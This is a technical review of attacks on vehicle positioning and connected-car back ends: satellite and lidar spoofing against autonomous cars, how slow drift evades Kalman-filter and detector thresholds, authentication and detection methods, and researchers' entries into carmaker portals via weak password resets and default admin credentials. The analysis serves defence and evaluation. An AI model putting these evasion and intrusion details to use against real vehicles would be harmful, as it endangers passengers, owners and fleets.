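*SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) that examines 121 papers on sensor attacks in detail, traces such errors step by step and states the conditions for each step. In satellite spoofing, false signals produce a wrong satellite position, then a wrong fused position, and finally a wrong route or a path that leaves the road. The satellite error carries into the fused position only if satellite input dominates the sensor fusion. If lidar, wheel and inertial data outweigh it, the error stops there. In lidar spoofing, false laser returns produce a wrong estimate of the car's motion, then a wrong position and a departure from the road.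 If the vehicle fuses several sensors, lidar has to dominate for the attack to work.

A false satellite track can distort a car's lidar image, because some systems use satellite data to correct for the car's movement during a scan. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is practical, because the attacker would need the victim's own lidar image to compute the false track.

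Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion. A high success rate against a single sensor is weak evidence that an attack would work on a vehicle that combines several.

### A false route that fits the real streets

A human driver soon notices a crude false position, because the navigation app says to turn where there is no road. Zeng and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this by shifting the car's apparent position to a nearby "ghost" location, from which the app computes a new route to the original destination. The attacker chooses the ghost location so that the new route has nearly the same turns and distances as a real route from the car's true position. The driver can then follow the app's directions on the actual roads, but they lead to the wrong place.

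The first of the team's three tests was a simulation on 600 recorded taxi trips, half in Manhattan and half in Boston, with the first false jump limited to 400 metres. Every trip had at least one workable false route, and the average was 335. For 599 trips, one of the routes included a stretch against the traffic. Reaching a chosen place was harder. In Manhattan, the attacker could typically reach about 70% of 500-metre-wide target areas within 500 metres of the original route, but only about 20% of those within 2 kilometres.

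In the second test, the researchers used real signals on the road to attack their own car, with one of them at the wheel. They did this after midnight in a suburban area and triggered the intended instructions in real time. For the third test, they recruited 40 people in the United States and China to make deliveries in a driving simulator, using Google Maps in an unfamiliar city. They fed false positions to the phone through software instead of by radio. Thirty-eight of the 40 followed the directions to the wrong destination, even though the false route used a motorway and the correct one used only local streets.

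This is strong evidence about drivers who follow an app in an unfamiliar city, but weaker evidence about driverless vehicles. A vehicle that compares its surroundings with a detailed map should detect a false position 400 metres from its true one, because the buildings around it won't match the map there. Vehicles that use satellites to choose their turns and cameras only to stay in their lane don't have this check.

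Inertial sensors don't catch every false satellite position. Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir, in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, studied trackers that compare satellite positions with measured turns and accelerations. City street layouts repeat, so three blocks, a right turn and two more blocks describe many different trips. The researchers' algorithms find destinations that a vehicle can reach while reporting a false route, without setting off the tracker's alarm. This works only for some destinations, because the real and false trips have to match turn for turn, so the researchers overstate their result when they say it makes any such monitoring useless.

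### When sensor fusion gives way

Engineers long expected sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, to defeat satellite spoofing. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, the driving system behind Baidu's robotaxis in China. The software used a Kalman filter to combine satellite, lidar and inertial data, and was accurate to about 5 centimetres.

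A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the position and a measure of its own uncertainty. Between measurements, it predicts the next position from the inertial sensors. When a satellite or lidar position $z$ arrives, the filter moves its prediction $x$ part of the way towards it. In one dimension,

$$\hat{x} = x + K(z-x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the measurement. The less certain the prediction, the further the estimate moves. The filter also needs a rule for outliers. A common one rejects a measurement when $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds 3.84, which means that it lies about two standard deviations from the prediction.

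This protection can also make the filter reject correct positions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the satellite position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the prediction has the same standard deviation, the filter rejects any position more than 28 centimetres away and moves halfway towards those it accepts, so one false position shifts the estimate by at most 14 centimetres. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the filter accepts a false position a metre away and moves 96% of the distance. Its computed uncertainty then falls to about 10 centimetres. A correct lidar position with a similar uncertainty is now 96 centimetres from the estimate, so the filter rejects it as an outlier.

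In what Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect, the false satellite position becomes the dominant input, the correct lidar positions no longer count, and the error grows exponentially. In their analysis, the effect was most strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter and in the lidar position. Rain, fog and an outdated map can all make lidar positions less reliable.

Fusion limited the effect of most attacks. The team searched exhaustively for the most damaging ten-second attacks on four minutes of recorded driving. In 76% of the time windows, even the best attack moved the position estimate less than 0.895 metres, the distance that would take a car off a local road. In 14%, it moved the estimate more than 2 metres. On artificial data without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate more than 8 centimetres. The ordinary noise and inaccuracy of real sensors made the larger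 errors possible.

An attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, so in the team's attack, FusionRipper, the attacker first applies a small constant offset and watches the car. If the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On six recordings of real driving, and given two minutes, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough that the car would leave the road in at least 97% of attempts and enter the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. On the recording where the team tried using only one of the two stages, at most 14% of attempts succeeded.

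Those rates come from the best settings for each recording, which the team found by trying many combinations. When the team chose settings in advance, with up to half a day of preparation, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. The main evaluation altered satellite positions in recorded data, and nobody transmitted false signals to a moving robotaxi. The evaluation also assumed the attacker already controlled the receiver and could follow the car while measuring its position precisely. Adding errors to the false positions changed the success rates by less than 4%, but Zhang and colleagues consider the need for continuous spoofing the attack's main bottleneck.

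*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a sophisticated spoofer can still evade fusion filters entirely if the false track matches both the car's real motion and the road network.

### Moving a vehicle with false walls

Lidar localisation works without satellites. The software takes the points that the lidar has just measured and looks for the position and heading at which they best fit a map or an earlier scan. If $T$ is a candidate position and heading, $p_i$ is a measured point and $e$ is the distance from that point, once placed on the map, to the nearest mapped surface, a typical method finds

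$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_i e(T p_i)^2$$

The accuracy of the position estimate depends on the surroundings. Between two long, smooth walls, the scan fits equally well if the software slides it forwards or backwards, so the vehicle's position along the road is uncertain. A side wall, a pillar or a parked lorry can remove that uncertainty. If the few useful features all lie in one direction, an attacker who corrupts that part of the scan can shift the whole estimate.

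Lidar spoofing misleads a vehicle about its position with a laser that imitates or overwhelms the sensor's own returns. The laser can add a fake wall or hide a real one across about 80 degrees of the sensor's view. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) predicts where on a route a vehicle is most exposed, and finds that vehicles are more exposed in open areas than on streets lined with buildings. In simulation, placing the laser at a location chosen by this method produced errors 12 to 15 times as large as placing it at random.

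They then attacked a real ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. The table gives the average error in its computed position.

| Localisation software | Real points hidden | False wall added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The last program is the most relevant to robotaxis because it uses a map made in advance. It had the smallest errors, but they were still roughly the width of a lane. In the simulations, its average error stayed below half a metre except at the most exposed places.

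Three features of the experiment made the attack easier. The vehicle used lidar alone, with no inertial or satellite data to check it against. It followed a known route. The researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to create more variation in exposure along the course, which also removed distant landmarks.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues' newer attack, described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), removes the first of these advantages and no longer needs open ground. It adds a false wall whose shape pulls the estimate in one consistent direction, and moves the wall gradually enough that the software doesn't discard it. In simulations at 100 places along each of three recorded drives, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. Two of the three programs they tested combine lidar with inertial sensors.

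In an indoor physical test, with a lidar and an inertial sensor on a small rig, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three programs. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers ran the software 100 times on each set of recorded sensor data rather than carrying out 100 separate attacks. The programs also mainly track movement from one scan to the next, and the researchers did not test whether a detailed map made in advance might correct some of the error. They add that the attack depends on knowing the lidar's scan pattern and may be less effective against newer sensors that randomise the timing of their pulses.

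### Interference at sea and in the air

Satellite interference is already routine in some regions, and official bodies documented it repeatedly in 2026. In their notices, they often describe it only as "interference", which can mean jamming, spoofing or both.

Interference has been frequent in the Gulf since the conflict between Iran and the United States began on 28 February 2026. In August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, stated that interference reports remained below their March peak and that physical attacks were the greater concern. On 24 September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) described recurring satellite interference in the Arabian Gulf. By 12 November, JMIC (2026) reported that navigation interference had increased there and persisted in the Strait of Hormuz.

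In the newspaper report *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, Harding (2026) writes that jamming is aimed at the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz, and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Those ships can't all have been passing through the strait, because JMIC counted about 34 US-assisted transits a day in early November and, at most, a few dozen others. Most were probably at anchor or elsewhere in the region, and some may have been affected only because they were within range of a jammer meant for something else.

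GPS interference in the Baltic region has disrupted airliners that were not its target. *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, says that aircraft crews near Stockholm reported strong interference on 21 and 22 November. Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, and declined to blame a foreign state without concrete evidence. The disruption coincided with a drone attack on a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship sailing with its tracker off. During the November interference, a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio and climb again, then landed on time after changing runway and approach direction.

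The problem also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), an opinion piece, opens with radio calls from seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach late on 29 January.

Spoofing at sea predates these incidents. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in and around Russia from 2016 onwards, which affected 1,311 civilian vessels. Most of those ships were probably bystanders too, since a transmitter used to protect a building or a port from drones affects every receiver in range.

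These reports concern ships and aircraft, so they are a poor guide to how many cars and trucks lose their position. An aircraft flying at 10 kilometres has a line of sight to transmitters more than 300 kilometres away. For a car, hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block most signals from beyond a few tens of kilometres. Road vehicles near a port or a border may still be within range, and a jammer in a nearby vehicle can affect them anywhere.

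### How exposed are robotaxis?

A robotaxi that localises mainly by lidar and map should cope well with the most common kind of interference. If jamming removes the satellite position, the car can still match its surroundings to the map. It may need satellites at start-up to decide which part of the map to search, but it would need them much less once it is moving. A sudden jump to a false position hundreds of metres away should fail the outlier test.

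Gradual spoofing is a more serious threat, but only when the lidar match is uncertain. The attacker must also stay near the car and keep up the false signal. The Apollo results show that such moments occurred in a production-grade system in 2020, but software, sensors and maps have since changed, so the results don't show how often they occur in the systems that Baidu or Waymo runs now. A car that also used its cameras to check its lane position against road markings would have a further defence. In the designs that Shen and colleagues studied, the cameras detected only obstacles, so nothing else would have detected the drift.

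Relying more on lidar makes a vehicle less vulnerable to false satellite signals but more vulnerable to laser attacks. For now, laser attacks are harder to carry out on a large scale. The laser needs a clear view of the sensor from within tens of metres and has to track it as it moves, so one device can affect only one passing car at a time. None of these lidar experiments used a commercial robotaxi with its full set of sensors.

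Driverless delivery vans may be easier targets than robotaxis. If a van drives the same 3 kilometres to a parcel station every day, an attacker has time to study the route and find its most exposed point, whereas a robotaxi's route changes with each passenger. If the maker has also saved money by fitting fewer or older sensors, the van more closely resembles the vehicle in the SLAMSpoof experiment.

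## How well can false positions be detected?

A defender can check for a counterfeit satellite signal in several ways. The signal may be too strong, arrive from the wrong direction, or lack a cryptographic mark that only the real satellite can make. The distances it produces may disagree with those from other satellites, and the resulting position may not match the vehicle's wheel sensors, cameras or map. These checks work well against crude attacks, but most of them miss an attack that shifts the position slowly and keeps it consistent with the vehicle's real motion.

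### Signal strength and direction

A spoofer usually has to overpower the genuine signals, so even a receiver with one antenna can check for a sudden rise in received power. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, this check is unreliable in city centres because reflections off buildings make the power fluctuate and set off false alarms. A spoofer that takes over gradually also avoids the sudden rise.

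The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake, because real satellites are spread across the sky and a single roadside transmitter sends all its counterfeit signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can work out each signal's direction by comparing its phase at each antenna, and raise an alarm if all the signals come from the same direction. To defeat this, an attacker would need several transmitters around the vehicle, all moving with it. But the antennas need specialised, synchronised hardware, which many vehicles don't have.

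### Proving that a signal came from a satellite

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) protects the navigation message, which describes a satellite's orbit and clock. The satellite sends a short cryptographic tag with its data and, about 30 seconds later, releases the key for checking it. By the time a forger has the key, receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it. OSNMA has been operational since 2025, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026).

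A receiver also needs to know when each signal arrived, and OSNMA doesn't protect that. An attacker can copy a genuine message with its tag and change the timing. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service closes much of this gap by encrypting part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual trial in which the authorities deliberately broadcast jamming and spoofing signals.

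*Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026), published by the EU's space programme agency, EUSPA, reports the first civil position calculated with both authenticated satellite data and authenticated distances to the satellites. The test used five satellites, only one more than a receiver needs, so it shows that the method works but not that drivers can use it yet. EUSPA plans to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational.

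GPS has no civil signal authentication in operation. A proposed system, Chimera, hides small secret marks in the ranging signal. The receiver stores the signal, obtains the key afterwards and checks whether the marks were in the right places and at the right power. Scott (2019) describes a fast version that works in 6-second periods and a slow one that works in 3-minute periods. A truck travelling at 30 metres a second covers 180 metres in 6 seconds and 5.4 kilometres in 3 minutes, so it can't just wait for the result. In *GPS Spoofing Resilience via NMA/Watermarks Authentication and IMU Prediction*, Esswein and Psiaki (2026) use inertial sensors to carry the position estimate forward until the receiver can authenticate the signal.

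Chimera is still an experiment. *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology* (Albon, 2025) reports the launch of NTS-3, the test satellite that carries it. In August 2026, *GNSS FC Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) described an adaptation of Chimera as a proposal for a future GPS service. Slides from the U.S. Space Force (2026) list the old L1 C/A signal, which has no authentication, as the fully operational civil signal.

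New signals also need new receivers. According to the vision-language paper, most autonomous vehicles on the road have hardware that can't process either OSNMA or Chimera.

### What authentication cannot stop

Authentication proves that a satellite generated a signal, but not that the signal came directly from the satellite. A replay attack, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) calls meaconing, rebroadcasts signals with their valid tags and marks intact. The copies always arrive late. A relay over 300 metres adds at least a microsecond, which appears as a sudden change in the receiver's clock error. A receiver that has tracked satellites continuously can check for that change. If the attacker jams the receiver first, its cheap clock may drift enough to hide the delay.

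Jamming can also disrupt authentication. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming. Their receiver kept tracking the satellites, but OSNMA checks failed for some of them and authentication was less available overall, even though nobody was spoofing the signals. The paper's abstract, reproduced in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), describes this weakness as previously understudied.

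The finding creates a dilemma for vehicle makers. If a vehicle rejects every signal that fails authentication, a jammer can leave it without a satellite position even when the receiver could still have computed one. If it falls back on unauthenticated signals, an attacker can jam first and then spoof.

### Consistency among satellites

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether the satellites agree with one another. A receiver needs four satellites for a position, so with only four there is nothing left over to check. A fifth can reveal a disagreement, and a sixth can help identify the faulty satellite. A common test adds up the squared misfits:

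$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(\rho_i-\hat\rho_i)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $\hat\rho_i$ is the distance implied by the best-fitting position and clock error, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. With genuine signals from eight satellites, $T$ averages 4. Noise alone pushes $T$ above 18.5 about one time in a thousand, so a receiver might raise an alarm when $T$ exceeds that value.

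Engineers designed RAIM to detect faulty satellites. A spoofer can defeat it by choosing one false position and computing all eight distances from it, so that they agree. RAIM is more useful when the attacker controls only some of the signals. If a receiver combines authenticated Galileo signals with spoofed GPS signals, for instance, the two groups give different positions.

### The innovation test and the slow drift

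The outlier rule in a Kalman filter is an innovation test. It rejects a measured position if the difference between that position and the filter's prediction, called the innovation, exceeds a limit.

In a hypothetical example, the difference normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the limit is 6 metres. If a spoofer moves the position 50 metres in one jump, the difference exceeds the limit and the check detects it immediately.

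A patient spoofer moves it 0.5 metres a second instead. Each second, the filter absorbs a fifth of the difference into its own estimate. Four fifths of the difference remain, and the attacker adds another half metre:

$$d_{k+1}=0.8\,d_k+0.5$$

The difference grows until the filter absorbs as much each second as the attacker adds. That happens when $0.2\,d=0.5$, so $d$ settles at 2.5 metres, well inside the limit.

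| Time since the attack began | False position is off by | Difference the filter tests | Estimate is off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 2.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 30 seconds | 15 m | 2.5 m | 13 m |
| 60 seconds | 30 m | 2.5 m | 28 m |

After a minute, the estimated position is off by 28 metres, and none of the false positions has exceeded the filter's limit. With ordinary noise, about 4% of them, or two or three a minute, would exceed it, but the filter would discard those and follow the rest. A monitor that counted rejections might detect the attack, because genuine signals would usually cause none in a minute.

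The test fails because each prediction starts from an estimate that the attacker has already shifted. A comparison over the whole minute avoids this because it starts from the position at the beginning of the minute and uses only the wheels and gyroscope to work out how far the vehicle has gone.

Suppose a van travels 600 metres in that minute while the false position drifts forwards, so that the distance is 630 metres by satellite and 600 metres by the wheels. If the wheel distance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 6 metres, and each satellite position has one of 2 metres, the difference between the two distances has a standard deviation of about 6.6 metres. The 30-metre gap exceeds a limit of three standard deviations, about 20 metres, so the attack is detected.

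If the reported position drifts sideways, the false track is less than a metre longer than the real one, so wheel measurements cannot detect the drift. The gyroscope can still show that the van never made the 3-degree turn that the satellite track implies.

An even slower attack can pass both checks. At 0.2 metres a second, the gap after a minute is only 12 metres. Waiting longer doesn't help if the wheel error comes from something constant, such as worn tyres, because the allowance for that error grows faster than the gap. After ten minutes, the van's position estimate could be almost 120 metres wrong.

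More precise inertial sensors can make false positions easier to detect. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes a monitor that adds up small discrepancies between satellite and inertial data and can detect deviations of a few centimetres in under a minute. Cameras can measure motion too, but their errors also accumulate. Matching camera images to a map stops the accumulation, but it requires a detailed, frequently updated map and works less well when the light, weather or season changes.

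### Three detectors and how their makers tested them

Researchers have tried to improve on fixed limits with machine learning. Three recent detectors compare the satellite data with the vehicle's actual motion, and all three have high reported detection rates.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms | Tested against an attacker who knew the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DBSCAN | Recorded drives with 25 simulated attacks of each type | 98.9% to 100% of attack readings | 0% to 1.4% of normal readings | No |
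| GPS-IDS | Small rover with real radio spoofing; simulated town | Average F1 score of 94.4% on the rover and 97.1% in simulation | 0.21% of normal readings | No |
| Vision-language detector | Recorded drives with edited coordinates | 10 of 10 wrong turns; 20 of 20 false movements; 53 or 56 of 60 false standstills | Not reported separately | No |

The detector in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, by Mohammadi and co-authors, uses a small neural network to predict how far the car should have moved, based on its speed and heading. It compares this prediction with the satellite data about ten times a second. DBSCAN is a clustering method, but here it amounts to a moving limit set at five standard deviations from the average error. The detector updates the average and the limit only with readings it classifies as normal, so an obvious attack can't loosen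 the limit.

The team used recordings of a car driven around the San Francisco Bay Area. In the hardest test, they moved the false position 1.41 metres at a time, just under a fixed limit of 1.79 metres, for 101 steps. The detector flagged every attack reading. But if each step corresponds to one comparison, as the limit implies, the position moved about 14 metres a second, nearly 30 times as fast as in the worked example. The test shows that the moving limit catches steps the fixed one misses, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a slow drift. The results for this test also contain an error. The reported accuracy is 98.4%, but accuracy can't be lower than the rates for both attack readings (100%) and normal ones (99.2%).

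In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) transmitted counterfeit GPS signals from less than 3 metres away to a rover one-tenth the size of a truck. They combined a physics-based model of how a vehicle steers with satellite data and other readings, for a total of 14 measurements, and trained seven kinds of classifier on them. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attack readings that the classifier caught.

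In the timed test, GPS-IDS detected the attack after 10 seconds, compared with 23 for the rover's own Kalman-filter check. The attack took 4 to 7 seconds to take effect. However, the test covered only one attack, which was crude. In the plotted example, the rover's reported speed reached 80 metres a second, when its real top speed was about 2.5.

The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one mistake among 482 scores and the team chose the alarm threshold on the same data. Performance depended heavily on the training data. The best classifier's F1 score fell to 78% when the team trained it on the smallest set of recordings and tested it on the largest.

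The vision-language detector, from July 2026, describes what the car is doing and checks whether the satellite track agrees. Its developers fine-tuned two existing models that process images and text. For every 4 seconds of driving, the model receives 12 camera frames and a sentence describing changes in speed, acceleration and rotation. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. If the satellite track shows a right turn but fewer than four of the latest eight frames show one, the system reports spoofing.

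The team gave the models extra training on 820 short clips from Tokyo, then tested them in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where cars drive on the other side of the road. The training raised the models' accuracy at identifying manoeuvres from between 23% and 32% to 95%. This is good evidence that they learned to recognise motion rather than features of Japanese streets.

There is less evidence on attacks. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%. The other tests used 4-second windows that can overlap, so 60 windows may represent far fewer separate events. For false movements and false standstills, the system calls the model only after the satellite speed differs from the wheel speed, so a much simpler check has already found the problem. Each call took about half a second on a server-class chip, although the system needed the model for only 14% of windows.

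A well-informed attacker could try to evade the moving limit by keeping every step within five standard deviations. A false route with the same turns as the real one, like those that Zeng and colleagues constructed, would give the vision-language detector few contradictions to find. Its developers place slow drift outside its main scope and leave attacks optimised against it to future work. Abrar and colleagues added noise to their signals to make them harder to detect, but their attacker knew only the vehicle's position.

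Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) explain in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that anomaly detectors can catch previously unseen attacks only if their model of normal behaviour is accurate. Errors in the model cause both false alarms and missed attacks. Duplicate sensors don't solve the problem, because an attacker who knows how to deceive one can often deceive the other.

### What false alarms cost a large fleet

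Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the operator of a large fleet. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day and checking its position once a second, would make 360 million checks a day. At the 0.21% rate from the rover test, it would produce 756,000 false alarms a day, or about 76 per vehicle. If each alarm took one minute to review, the operator would need more than 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. If one vehicle a day were under attack, its alarms would be almost impossible to find among the false ones.

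To limit the fleet to ten false alarms a day, the detector could raise only one in every 36 million checks. None of the three studies collected enough data to measure a rate that low.

An operator could wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the 756,000 false alarms to about three a day and add only two seconds of delay. But errors are rarely independent. A tall building can distort satellite signals for many seconds, and for every vehicle that passes. A longer wait also gives a real attacker more time.

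The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ignoring one satellite reading does almost no harm, so a filter can use a limit of three standard deviations, which rejects one genuine position in 370. Stopping the vehicle is far more disruptive, so it requires much stronger evidence. A sensible system would use a sensitive test to discard readings and a stricter one, based on several sensors over a longer time, to decide whether the vehicle is under attack.

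### Other sources of position

A vehicle could also compare its satellite position with one from an independent radio system, such as satellites in low orbit. A satellite 1,000 kilometres overhead is about 20 times closer than a GPS satellite, so with the same transmitting power its signal would be about 400 times as strong on the ground. A jammer would then need 400 times the power or have to be 20 times closer. The real advantage would probably be smaller, since small satellites tend to transmit less power.

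This technology is at an early stage. ESA received the first navigation signal from its small Celeste IOD-1 satellite on 8 April 2026, according to Inside GNSS (2026). The American company Xona is preparing a commercial signal called Pulsar, and manufacturers are adding it to their test equipment.

Transmitters on the ground can be stronger still, and they can use frequencies far from those of GPS, so a jammer built for one won't necessarily affect the other. However, they need a network of masts, and the positions they give may be too coarse to keep a truck in its lane, though good enough to show that it is in the wrong town. The United States is still considering its options. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports on a House hearing in June whose witnesses included representatives of broadcasters and ground-based systems.

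Either ground-based source could be forged unless it has its own authentication. The vehicle also has to compare it with GPS continuously, so that an attacker must falsify both consistently. If the vehicle switches to ground signals only when it loses GPS, an attacker can jam the satellite signals and then forge only the ground signals.

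## What can an intruder do through the cloud that vehicles obey?

A false order from its operator's server can make a vehicle do the wrong thing even if the vehicle computes its position correctly. An intruder on that server doesn't need to transmit radio signals or follow the target in a car. The damage depends on which commands the server can send, and to how many vehicles.

### The path of a remote command

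When a customer taps "unlock" in a carmaker's app, an identity service signs the customer in, usually with a password and a one-time code. The app sends the command to the carmaker's back end, which passes it over the mobile network to the telematics unit in the car. The unit puts a message on the car's internal network, and the door controller releases the locks. When an employee sends the same command from a staff console, it typically joins this path at the back end.

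Each stage needs its own authentication and its own authorisation.

| Stage | Authentication | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Is this the person the account belongs to? | Which services may this account use? |
| Back end | Does the request carry valid proof of a login? | May this account send this command to this vehicle? |
| Mobile network | Are the vehicle's SIM card and the network genuine? | Which servers may open a connection to the vehicle? |
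| Telematics unit | Did the command come from the maker's back end? | Is the command acceptable now, for instance an engine start only while parked? |
| Internal network | Often none, because many controllers accept any well-formed message | May the telematics unit send messages to this controller? |

The proof of login is usually a token, a string of data that the app attaches to each request in place of the password. In the apps examined in *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026), logging in was not enough to command a car, because the app first had to exchange its login session for tokens. The back end then checked the token, which was its only evidence of who was holding the phone. Shah (2026) writes in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, "Once you have that auth token, it's pretty much game over."

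Encrypting the link between the back end and the vehicle stops an eavesdropper from reading or changing commands, but it doesn't help when the back end itself issues the bad command. If an intruder logs in as the owner and requests an unlock, the back end encrypts the command and delivers it like any other. The car verifies that the command came from the back end and unlocks its doors.

However, a stolen login doesn't change which messages the vehicle's internal network allows. If the network blocks steering messages from the telematics unit, an intruder with full control of the back end can't steer the car, at least until the intruder can also replace the vehicle's software.

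### From the Jeep to Subaru's staff portal

In 2015, security researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee that lacked those internal rules. They got in through its infotainment system, which runs music and other media, and went on to control the steering, brakes and accelerator, as gHale (2026) recounts in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a fix, according to Öz (2026) in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*.

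The Jeep researchers attacked a computer in the car, while Sam Curry and Shubham Shah look for weaknesses in carmakers' websites, which anyone can reach over the internet. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes how they started with Subaru's customer app in November 2024 and found its authorisation sound. They then looked for an employee site and found an administration portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service, on the public internet.

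The portal reset an employee's password without confirming that the employee had asked for it. The second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, so the server never enforced it. Once inside, the pair needed only a customer's surname and postcode, or a number plate, to find a car. They could start or stop its engine, lock or unlock it and see where it was. They could also download a year of past positions, accurate to within 5 metres. For the car Curry had bought for his mother, the download contained 1,600 positions.

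To check that no hidden safeguard would stop them, they asked a friend for her number plate, added themselves to her car as authorised users and unlocked it. She received no message about either step. By Curry's account, the portal covered nearly every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The pair reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November, and Subaru fixed it within about 16 hours. Curry, who published the case in January 2025, writes that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously.

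Subaru's fix closed the unauthorized way into the portal but did not by itself reduce what employees could do there. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car in California without raising an alarm, because such lookups were part of the job. The same lookups by a thief using that employee's password would have looked just as normal.

### Two unnamed carmakers in 2026

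In February 2026, Shah and Curry got into the login servers of two carmakers that asked not to be named. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) reports that both makers used the same identity platform, ForgeRock, and had left an administrator's console running with its default password. ForgeRock tells customers in its guide to remove or protect that console before going live. Shah and Curry got past a filter meant to keep outsiders away from it.

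The researchers could then change a customer's email address and password, log in through the normal app and receive the same tokens as the owner. While the owner of a test car stood next to it, they unlocked the doors, started and stopped the engine, and locked the car again. The session also showed the car's location and telemetry (Mascellino, 2026, *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*).

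An owner would have noticed little, because the takeover didn't log the owner out of the app and the pair could redirect the account's alerts to their own phone. The pair could have opened a session for any customer account on the affected servers, but the makers are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many vehicles those accounts cover. Both makers fixed the problem within about two hours of the report and replaced the exposed credentials.

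In July, the pair found another route through Australian systems. A staff tool allowed searches of customer accounts with very little checking, so a number plate was enough to identify the owner. The tool couldn't unlock a car, but the maker's public web code contained administrator credentials for the identity service, apparently intended for a test system, and these could be used to reach customers' accounts and cars. The Hacker News reports that the two attacks together reached the brands' cars in Australia, the United States and Canada, although the researchers tested the February attack in full only on American accounts and vehicles. Shah gives no date for an Australian fix, and Mascellino notes that neither write-up indicates whether the researchers looked for earlier misuse.

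Dealers' systems can be just as powerful. *Unexpected Connections*, a conference talk summary on InfoconDB, describes how a researcher created a national administrator account on a carmaker's dealer platform and needed only a person's name to find and start a car. The account gave access to more than 1,000 American dealers, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars*. The carmaker found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws before.

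### Unlocking a car is not steering it

In all of these cloud cases, the researchers used only the functions of an owner's app and did not steer, brake or accelerate a moving car. A burglar or a stalker could do serious harm with those functions, but the Jeep attack is a different and more dangerous kind of failure. Headlines often describe both as "remote control".

The distinction is less reassuring for a fleet operator, because an intruder with the dispatcher's rights can divert a driverless van without touching its steering. Human taxi drivers in Moscow also followed false orders. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* reports that weak access controls at telematics and fleet-management companies let researchers track and dispatch police cars, ambulances and trucks. Manipulating routes through such orders would have worked however well the vehicles protected their internal networks.

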